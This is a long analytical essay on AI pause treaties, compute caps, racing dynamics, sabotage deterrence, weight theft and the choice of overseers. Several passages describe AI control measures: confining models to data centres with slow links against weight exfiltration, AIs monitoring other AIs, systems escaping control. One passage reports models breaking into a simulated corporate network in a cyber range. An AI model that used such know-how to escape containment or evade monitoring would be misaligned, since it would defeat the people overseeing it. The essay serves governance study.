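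Limits on research would slow that process down, and without them, stopping the big training runs would achieve very little. Anthropic recently put off its main training run by about six weeks while its research went on. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. By the same modelling, if every improved model had to wait 60 to 90 days before doing AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two months later.

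Enforcing limits on research would require monitoring people. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors might also find a model built with an unapproved method, which would be evidence of forbidden work. Governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, which provides a precedent. But monitoring researchers raises civil liberties concerns that monitoring chips does not, and much AI research consists of thinking, which can't be detected from electricity use.

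The broadest measure is to stop chips from improving, or to get rid of existing ones. This would prevent the gradual fall in price that would otherwise let ordinary people buy a dangerous amount of compute. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If price-performance keeps doubling every two years, the same compute will cost about $16,000 in 2035. Cheating would be relatively easy to spot because advanced chip factories are few and conspicuous, and individuals would face less surveillance than under limits on research. But everyone who uses a computer would lose the benefit of better chips, and Alexander thinks that stopping progress in chips and algorithms entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown.

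### An agreement to stop

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI combine most of these measures in a draft treaty. They want a halt that could last for decades if alignment takes that long. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under economic pressure if those incentives failed.

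The treaty sets two thresholds for training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need the coalition's approval, and inspectors watch the run.
- Below 10²², anybody may train anything without asking, as long as the research itself is legal.

The ban is strict enough that developers could not have trained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Existing models could stay in service. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and guessing too high would be far worse than guessing too low.

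The coalition has to find the chips to enforce the thresholds. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, power use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each superpower would assume the other was hiding something. Inspectors would have permanent physical access to the monitored sites from the start, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some visits.

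The limits on cluster size and training compute are fairly consistent with each other. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of the permitted size could not break the ban quickly. However, it could pass 10²², the threshold for requiring approval, in under three weeks, and an owner who skipped approval would probably not be caught.

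Better algorithms would change this. If their efficiency improved threefold a year, then after three years a twelve-month run on sixteen chips would be equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁴ operations at the original efficiency. That is roughly the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, which isn't alarming because anyone can already download that model. At tenfold a year, the same run would be equivalent to 2 × 10²⁶ operations, or two hundred times the cap. The draft treaty uses the threefold rate, while Scher's separate estimate for developers who are catching up was about twentyfold over the following year.

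That is why the treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues concede that such bans are normally a bad idea. But they argue that if algorithms kept improving, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it is not clear that anyone could monitor them. They also worry about sudden jumps, since the transformer alone equalled about two years of average progress, and about approaches to AI that might need far less compute. They hope to keep the ban narrow, and would exempt self-driving cars and other specialised systems. Compliance should be easier to check because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

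None of this stops a country that breaks the rules openly. The coalition could respond with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and then with any other means its members have to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the offender. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against weapons programmes, so it presumably includes sabotage and air strikes. A country that already had its chips could move quickly and leave others little time to respond. If governments had scrapped the chips and the factories, the country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against scrapping them because they want people to keep the AI they already use.

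They acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that secrets might leak through inspections, and that governments could misuse the monitoring. They also admit that leaders might have to choose between letting a suspected secret project continue and withdrawing from the agreement so they can build superintelligence themselves.

### An agreement to go slowly

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*. It describes Plan A, a plan in which the United States and China spend the 2030s building superintelligence slowly and in public instead of trying to hold it off for as long as possible. In announcing it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stressed that Plan A is a recommendation and that superintelligence in their story would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not intervened.

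It is a year-by-year story in which the American government is unusually wise and everybody else behaves normally, cheating included. The two countries make their deal in 2029. China accepts because it shares some of the fears and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. They then do three things:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips.
2. They track down the existing chips and tell each other where they are.
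3. They move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors can inspect.

Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Once it is ready, the two countries let AI advance up to a shared capability limit, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as able as the smartest humans and use them to work on alignment. They keep these AIs in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and they have other AIs watch everything these AIs do. Around 2040, if they are very sure that alignment works, they put aligned AIs in charge of the most dangerous decisions, such as nuclear launches, and superintelligence follows.

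Plan A therefore includes a pause, but for much of the time it only paces AI development. It also differs from a vetted-group build because all AI research is public and dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. Plan A calls the resulting balance "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

Scher and colleagues expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, and the missing 1.5% is a serious weakness. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand to estimate that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, close to a separate estimate based on supply. (The author notes that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.) If China hid 1.5% of that, it would keep 42,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% efficiency, they would exceed Scher and colleagues' cap in less than a day and perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, five hundred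 times the cap.

Alexander reports that, by the AI Futures Project's calculation, such a hidden project would still need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement and a decisive advantage. That can be consistent with the cap, which is deliberately set far below any level that anyone thinks is certainly dangerous. But finding 98.5% of the chips would be hard. Even for chips smuggled into China alone, the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom. And with all research public, a hidden project could use others' ideas without having to develop them itself.

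The policy on research caused the sharpest dispute in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement. One reader thought that if research were published freely, somebody would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controls on data centres useless. The reader wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading results. An author of the plan replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to it if there were political will for it. The plan does include other measures meant to slow algorithmic progress.

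Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials shared a secret algorithm of that kind. Each government could run it covertly, and neither could be sure that the other was not already doing so. The first reader answered, in effect, that this would still be very bad news, but better than everybody having it. Secrecy seems likely to delay small groups, but it does little to restrain the two governments, which could hide the most chips.

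### A few years or a few decades

Carlsmith thinks controls on compute alone could sustain a pause for a few years but perhaps not for decades. That seems sensible when applied to the treaty's thresholds. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a cap that starts at 10²⁴ operations has to fall to 10²² in a little over four years to offset the improvement, or in two years if they improve tenfold a year. A single H100 can perform 10²² operations in about ten months, so inspectors would by then have to look for individual chips.

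Longer estimates assume further restrictions. Scher and colleagues' estimate of decades depends on restricting research. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion would cut the world's supply of compute heavily and let algorithms keep improving at the slower pace that would result, and thought this might add 15 to 30 years in many cases. That is plausible if most algorithmic progress depends on large experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, but much too optimistic if it doesn't.

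Politics may end a pause before technology does. Alexander points out that START and New START, the nuclear arms treaties between America and Russia, lasted a few decades before breaking down over Ukraine, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He concludes that any agreement on AI should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

Better inspections would not necessarily keep countries in a pause. Plan A's supporters call its verification "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that both sides would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. His better point is that monitoring can reveal violations but cannot give a country a reason to keep complying after its leaders or its relative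 strength have changed. A country that falls behind under an agreement will want to leave even if nobody has cheated.

No such agreement is close. In September, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping deal to slow AI unlikely, though he saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign anything that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Plan A at least offers China equality. The think tank IFP recommends work that could start without a treaty, including building a fully verifiable data centre as a demonstration and developing ways for intelligence agencies to monitor foreign compute on their own. The monitoring is probably more useful in the short run, since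 it doesn't require anyone's consent.

### Whether stopping is simpler than building carefully

One practical advantage of a complete shutdown over a controlled build is that the overseers would have less to judge. If all large-scale training were illegal, they would only have to find out whether it was happening, whereas if some were legal, they would have to decide whether each new model was safe enough. Nobody knows how to do that reliably, and Scher and colleagues note that this includes regulators and international standards bodies. Lifland, who supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, accepts that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment.

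The advantage shrinks as a shutdown makes more exceptions. Scher and colleagues' own treaty would let people run existing models and train medium-sized ones, so inspectors would have to tell running from training and approved methods from new ones. The simplest shutdown, switching the chips off and scrapping them, would take away services that more than a billion people use.

Scher and colleagues stress that governments need to start the shutdown before anybody trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also have to control the running of models, which takes far fewer chips than training. They would have to do the same if an AI could automate AI research. AI already does a growing share of that research, so a ban on training alone is less adequate now than it was when Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty in 2025.

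A shutdown is probably easier to check than a controlled build, but it is harder to get anyone to accept. Plan A gives each government something it wants, including cures for diseases and very fast economic growth, while the main benefit of a shutdown is avoiding a disaster that many of their officials don't believe will happen.

### One company stopping alone

All this depends on governments acting. If they don't, a careful company has to decide whether to stop alone. Anthropic said in June that developers needed a way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. But according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), it also warned that stopping alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on.

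Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, gave the fullest version of that objection on 31 October. If the world never agrees to a global pause, the careful companies' lead is the only time anyone has. His fallback plan saves that lead for the last moment, because the companies can then do alignment research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. A company with a six-month lead that stops today spends those six months studying weaker systems and is then overtaken. In his view, stopping unconditionally gives up the fallback plan for at most a tiny improvement in the chance of a global pause.

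Irving replied three days later that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause, and that his conclusions don't hold for a limited or conditional one. If a company pauses but resumes training when nobody follows, it loses some but not all of its lead. In the meantime, its researchers have worked on alignment and its competitors have seen that a pause is possible. The company could also refine its definition of a pause over time, so that others could eventually adopt it.

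The two also disagree about which promise is easier to get. Irving denies that it is easier to get a company to promise to pause if its rivals do than to promise to pause first. The conditional promise obliges the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why. Companies seldom act on such evidence, whereas their managers at least know how to stop.

This is a good point, but the same ambiguity returns at the end of Irving's pause. Suppose that after two months one rival has slowed a little, another has promised to consider pausing and a third has said nothing. The company must then decide whether the others have followed. Its investors will say they haven't, and its safety researchers may well want to extend the pause. A date and a test announced in advance would help, although rivals could then wait for the date.

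Answering Alexander on 2 November, Mowshowitz agreed that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope lies in doing the fallback well, which he considered the strongest part of Alexander's case. He still expected reasonable forms of stopping to improve both plans, because the same actions can slow the race and make companies take alignment more seriously. He also thought the practical differences were smaller than they first appear. That is true of a conditional pause, but Alexander's objection remains strong against a company that promises never to restart, whatever its rivals do.

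Lifland would apply the conditional approach to a whole country. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That is very little time to negotiate a treaty, though much longer than a single company would have if it paused alone.

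### Whether a pause might never end

Some people worry instead that a pause would last too long. In 2023, Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) was unsure whether a short pause would do more good than harm, but argued that people should also consider what happens if a pause becomes indefinite. The moratorium on nuclear tests above ground began in 1958 and became a treaty in 1963. Bans on human cloning and on editing inherited genes have also stayed in place in much of the world. It is unclear whether governments will ever lift any of these, unless they become impossible to enforce. A permanent ban on advanced AI would deprive humanity of everything that AI might have done for it, and the power needed to enforce the ban could itself become a danger.

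The examples are real, but that exception matters a lot for AI. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is as easy to detect now as it was in 1963, and setting one off earns no money. The cloning ban survives partly because few people badly want to break it. Training a powerful AI, by contrast, gets cheaper and harder to detect every year, and whoever does it may become extremely rich.

A newer version of the worry is about money. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argued on 30 November that AI progress depends on better chips, which come slowly, and on growing investment, which depends on momentum. A pause, in this view, would break the momentum, frighten investors and probably cause an "AI winter", a long period in which funding dries up. The author considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and thinks there may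 never be a better chance to build it than now.

Investors could lose confidence and a restart might be slow, but an AI winter without a ban would eventually end by itself. If chips keep improving at the rate of the last two decades, a training run that costs $10 billion today will cost about $300 million in ten years and $10 million in twenty, even without any new ideas about algorithms. At those prices, a restart wouldn't need a worldwide investment boom.

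Katja Grace had already addressed the general worry on 10 November. She thinks a pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, and she compares people who would take large risks to avoid that outcome to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it. She suspects that people who worry about this underestimate their successors' ability to decide for themselves.

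This argument is persuasive about forgetting, but less so about institutions. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions after alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts broadly agree that their methods will work for superintelligence. Such a record is hard to build without the systems that the treaty forbids, and a cautious expert can always ask for another year. An agency whose staff and budget exist to enforce a ban may be reluctant to report that the danger has passed. A pause could easily last too long, even if it didn't last forever.

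How long a pause should last depends partly on what else might go wrong in the meantime. Alexander expects the danger from AI to fall as researchers use the delay, while the danger from things AI might have prevented, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, adds up. He thinks it would take decades, rather than centuries, for another year of waiting to do more harm than good.

The argument for building first starts from the premise that no pause can last, which contradicts the fear that a pause would never end. Someone who is unsure which will happen can give some weight to both objections, but the probabilities of the two outcomes can't add up to more than 100%. If there is a 90% chance that a pause would collapse within twenty years, there is at most a 10% chance that it would last forever.

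A pause would collapse early only if either algorithms kept improving without large experiments or chips kept getting cheaper, and someone outside the agreement or secretly breaking it was willing to use them. It would never end only if governments controlled research and hardware as well as training, in every capable country, for generations, and neither the United States nor China ever decided that it would do better by leaving. A pause that relies on chip controls and compute caps is much more likely to collapse early than to last forever. A permanent pause becomes a serious possibility only if governments adopt the broadest measures, which they have so far shown the least interest in.

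## Whether a chosen group can get and keep a lead

If a pause is likely to collapse early, it matters who is ready to build when it does. A vetted group helps only if it reaches superintelligence first and has time to spare for safety work. It can get that time either by staying ahead of rivals who remain free to build, or by having governments ban everyone else from building superintelligence.

### Banning everyone else

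*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the best-known plan for a ban with one exception. Only the consortium could train models using more than 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues' treaty bans training altogether. Cloud companies would block larger runs by their customers, and governments would keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict exports to countries that did not join.

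The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and try to rebuild them in a form that researchers can understand and set limits on. It would move on to more capable models only after showing that the previous ones were safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Member states would share the benefits, probably beginning with narrow scientific tools for medicine.

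MAGIC is therefore a pause for everyone except one builder, and it has all the enforcement problems of a pause. Inspectors would still have to find hidden chips, and members could still leave. Checks by cloud companies would catch a customer who rents chips, but not a government that owns them. *Taking control* (2023), which repeats the proposal, credits the global compute cap with keeping the consortium out of a race. If the cap fails, the consortium becomes a slow competitor in that race.

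This cap, like any cap on compute, would have to fall as algorithms improve, as Hausenloy and colleagues accept. Their paper explicitly leaves out whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what rules would enforce it, and those two questions are most of the difficulty.

Unlike a complete halt, a working consortium keeps producing ideas worth stealing. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller model. If it leaked, somebody could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. The researchers therefore propose vetting the consortium's research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

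MAGIC has an advantage over a plain pause because members would get something for complying and could hope that the ban would end with a safe system. But they would have to give up their own projects for a joint one, and most of them couldn't see its most important results.

### Spending a lead

Outrunning rivals requires no treaty, which is much of its appeal. Once ahead, the group can slow down and work on safety until the others catch up. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and points out that the size of the lead limits the delay. A developer six months ahead can stop for six months or run at half speed for twelve, giving up six months of progress either way. If several developers are racing to build a lead they can later burn, they may all fail to get far ahead. At present the leading models are only a few months apart.

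Aschenbrenner's case for an American project relied on this idea. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead for extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself. It would then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

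A three-month lead might be enough for a great deal of alignment work if thousands of capable AIs were doing it, although somebody would first have to establish that those AIs were trustworthy. But the plan also relies on the lead to strengthen the United States' bargaining position with China, and each month given to alignment would shrink the lead and weaken that position.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt the plan's assumptions about China and the American government. China would have to let the United States finish without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation without doing Americans more harm than they could bear. The American government would have to care enough about alignment to use up its lead working on it. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance".

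### A race between two countries

Whether anyone needs a lead depends on what the rival will do. Carlsmith describes a race between two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and any survivors live in a world run by the rival. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the world order ends up somewhere between what you want and what the rival wants.

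If the rival is certain to rush, the case for rushing too is strong, since winning would both lower the risk of extinction and lead to a better world if humanity survives. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and more influence over the future may not be worth that increase.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. In that case, each side would prefer restraint if the other showed restraint, and would prefer to race if the other raced.

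Carlsmith's numbers give a stag hunt only if life under the rival would be tolerable. We can calculate how tolerable by counting extinction as 0 and a world led by your own country as 1. We assume that mutual restraint leads to a world halfway in value between yours and the rival's, that each side is equally likely to win if both rush, and that the rival's judgments mirror yours, including about which side is more careful.

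| What the two countries do | Value to you if a rival-led world is worth 0.5 | Value to you if a rival-led world is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| You rush, the rival holds back | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| You hold back, the rival rushes | 0.20 | 0 |

If you value a world led by your rival half as much as one led by your own country, the race is a stag hunt, and your best choice is to do whatever the rival does. If you consider a rival-led world as bad as extinction, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. You then do better by rushing whatever the rival does, even though both countries would be better off if both held back. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when a rival-led world is worth about a ninth as much as your own, so only people who consider foreign domination nearly as bad as extinction face the harder game.

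A stag hunt doesn't require much trust either. If a rival-led world is worth 0.5, holding back is the better choice when you are at least 46% confident that the rival will do the same. But this threshold depends heavily on the assumption that going slowly reduces the risk to 10%. If it only reduced the risk to 30%, you would need to be 86% confident, and if the risk stayed above a third, rushing would be better whatever the rival did. The case for mutual restraint therefore depends on how much researchers would reduce the risk with the extra time.

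Carlsmith mentions another possibility that favours restraint even more. If both countries rush and both finish, either system might escape control. If the two risks were independent, humanity would have only a 20% chance of surviving both. Rushing against a rival who rushes would then be worth 0.15, compared with 0.20 for holding back, and holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

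The model fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that country will race whatever its rival does and won't want an agreement. This serious problem may apply to the country that is ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

They are less sure that China is racing, at least in public. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they cite, considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a stag hunt, such a story can become true even if it starts out false, because China has good reason to race if it thinks the United States is racing. A vetted American group could have the same effect, because Chinese officials would see a well-funded American attempt to build superintelligence first, even if the group's members think of themselves as the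 cautious ones.

### The Manhattan Trap

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous.

War is the most immediate danger. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this:

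- China hasn't noticed what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely given its size.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning the race itself, in which case the American lead is too small to leave time for safety.

The last of these is the most awkward for a vetted group, because the group wants a lead long enough to give it time to work on alignment, and that kind of lead is also the most likely to provoke an attack.

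A developer could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very quickly, because rivals would otherwise keep up. But such fast improvement would also make the developer more likely to lose control of the AI, because it would leave little time to test methods of control or invent new ones. If the developer did keep control, a handful of people would hold overwhelming power in their own country.

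These extra dangers matter even to someone who thinks a rival-led world would be as bad as extinction. In the table above, that person rushes because rushing is worth 0.50, which is more than 0.45. If rushing also brought more than a 10% chance of a ruinous war or a coup, its value would fall below 0.45 and the game would become a stag hunt again. Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion without these numbers. They call the situation a "trust dilemma" and argue that inspections need only be good enough to make each side fairly confident in the other.

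Racing to build superintelligence carries a real risk of war, but war is far from automatic, because a government can take superintelligence seriously enough to spend billions on it but not seriously enough to bomb a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues doubt that policymakers would start a war over something that many of them regard as science fiction and that looks harmless from outside. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

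Katzke and Futerman are also too optimistic about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI, so that inspectors could check it without seeing much else. But in 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and use them to help build the next ones, so inspectors would have to look inside some of the world's largest businesses.

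### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect states to interfere with each other's projects, but they think this could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival bidding for dominance would sabotage the project before it can succeed. It would start covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, they should all be deterred from trying.

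One objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that rivals could draw the line at AI doing AI research entirely on its own, rather than helping humans do it. They expect it to take months or years to get from there to superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond.

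That distinction was clearer in 2025 than it is now. AI has since taken over much more of the work of building its successors, and no single day will mark the point when it does all of it. A government could choose a measurable threshold instead, but a researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that more concrete red lines are less closely tied to the danger they are meant to represent.

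Rivals might also misread what they see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials notice China stockpiling chips and order sabotage, when China is only expanding its cloud services. Officials could also miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. In January 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which cost far less to develop than its American competitors, surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. Closer spying would help, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal some of the research behind it.

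A threat of sabotage also has to be believable. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also judges deterrence by sabotage unlikely to be effective or stable.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that comparisons with nuclear deterrence are misleading, because MAIM works by disrupting a project in advance and so doesn't depend on surviving a first strike or knowing who carried one out. Governments can also be deliberately vague about their limits, as the United States is about cyberattacks on its infrastructure. They add that most of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM. This last reply is a good one, since governments that reject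 the theory may still sabotage each other.

MAIM, though, conflicts with the secrecy and protection a vetted group would need to keep its lead. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to remain visible and vulnerable, and advise against protecting them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals would be left with only the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. An international group has less to fear, because its most capable potential attackers could be members.

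### How leaders lose a lead

The quickest way to lose a lead is to have the model stolen. Anybody who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) and enough chips can run it. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A thief with few chips would run fewer copies than the owner and improve them more slowly, but would start from the owner's level. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends heavy spending on protecting weights because nobody can take back stolen ones.

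Plan A's slow outside connections are one defence, because copying out a terabyte at a kilobyte a second would take about 32 years. That speed is enough for a small team to read what the model writes, but far too slow for a company with millions of customers. Slow connections also don't stop someone from carrying out a drive or taking an idea to a rival, and an important improvement to an algorithm may fit on a few pages or in a researcher's memory.

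Staff who leave can legally take such ideas with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Sutskever left OpenAI and then started Safe Superintelligence. Hausenloy and colleagues would try to stop this at MAGIC by dividing researchers into separate compartments, monitoring their lives outside work, threatening leakers with prison and forbidding them to do similar work elsewhere. Katzke and Futerman expect such conditions to put off some of the best people. They also note that a project kept in one secure place is easier to destroy in a single attack.

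Rivals can use distillation to learn from a model without stealing it. A group could prevent this by releasing nothing, but it would lose income and much of what it learns from users. Hausenloy and colleagues quote Amodei as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do.

Even perfect secrecy doesn't prevent rivals from making the same discovery themselves. They read the same published research and hire from the same universities.

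### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as evidence that a large project can keep secrets, while Katzke and Futerman cite it as evidence of the opposite. Before Hiroshima, the public knew almost nothing about the project, but Soviet intelligence knew a great deal.

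Much of what the Soviet Union learned about the American bomb through spying came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who acted mainly out of communist conviction. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. British security officers had cleared Fuchs to work on the bomb, which is a reason to doubt that careful vetting can identify a trustworthy group.

Spying only partly explains how soon the Soviet Union got the bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without spies, the American monopoly would probably have lasted five or six years instead of four. Soviet scientists were capable of building a bomb themselves, and after Hiroshima they knew that it could be done.

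American officials also misjudged how long they had. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, which was about four years too late. A government that uses its lead to work on safety needs to know how much of the lead is left, and an error that large would ruin a plan to finish just before the other side caught up.

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, which is much longer than any AI company's present lead. But that was partly because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors even after it had the design. A country that steals a model's weights has the finished product, and may already have the chips to run it. During those four years, the United States also failed to get its plan for international control of atomic energy accepted, so its lead did not produce a lasting settlement.

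### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice.

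The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By December OpenAI had models that could do much more than Mythos Preview had done in the spring. In April Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended network. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

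The institute had turned off the OpenAI models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access. Even so, the timing is roughly as expected. A model seven months ahead of the trend in April should have lost its lead by November, even if no rival stole anything or made an unusual breakthrough. Anthropic was also training new models throughout. If it had stopped in April to use its lead for safety work, it would have been further behind by December.

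This doesn't mean that Anthropic had lost its lead in general. Hacking is only one ability, Anthropic had newer models than Mythos Preview by then, and in November the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra overall. The two months were also how long Anthropic chose to restrict such a model before releasing Fable 5, and it might have managed longer.

Project Glasswing is a rare example of a company using a lead for safety. Two months of early access helped because the organisations given it knew how to look for flaws in their software and fix them. A group that stopped just short of superintelligence would have a much harder job, because nobody has a reliable way to find the flaws in an AI's aims or to tell whether any remain.

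## Who would choose the overseers, and on what grounds

A group that has gained some time still needs somebody with the authority to tell it to stop. Setting up such overseers means choosing who appoints them, what qualities the appointers test for, and who can dismiss an overseer who turns out badly. The power to dismiss probably matters more than the qualities, since it lets somebody correct a mistake in the other two choices, but people who describe the ideal overseers tend to focus on their qualities.

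### A company's founders or board

Founders and directors know the technology and many of the candidates, and they can appoint overseers at once, without waiting for a law. Anthropic did something like this in 2023 with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members can elect a majority of the company's board. The board picked the first trustees after a year of interviews, looking for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI. Those trustees would then elect their successors. But investors kept final control over the overseers, because a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

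OpenAI's directors had a stronger power on paper, and in November 2023 they used it to dismiss Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. A right to dismiss gives directors little control if staff and investors can make the consequences of using it too damaging.

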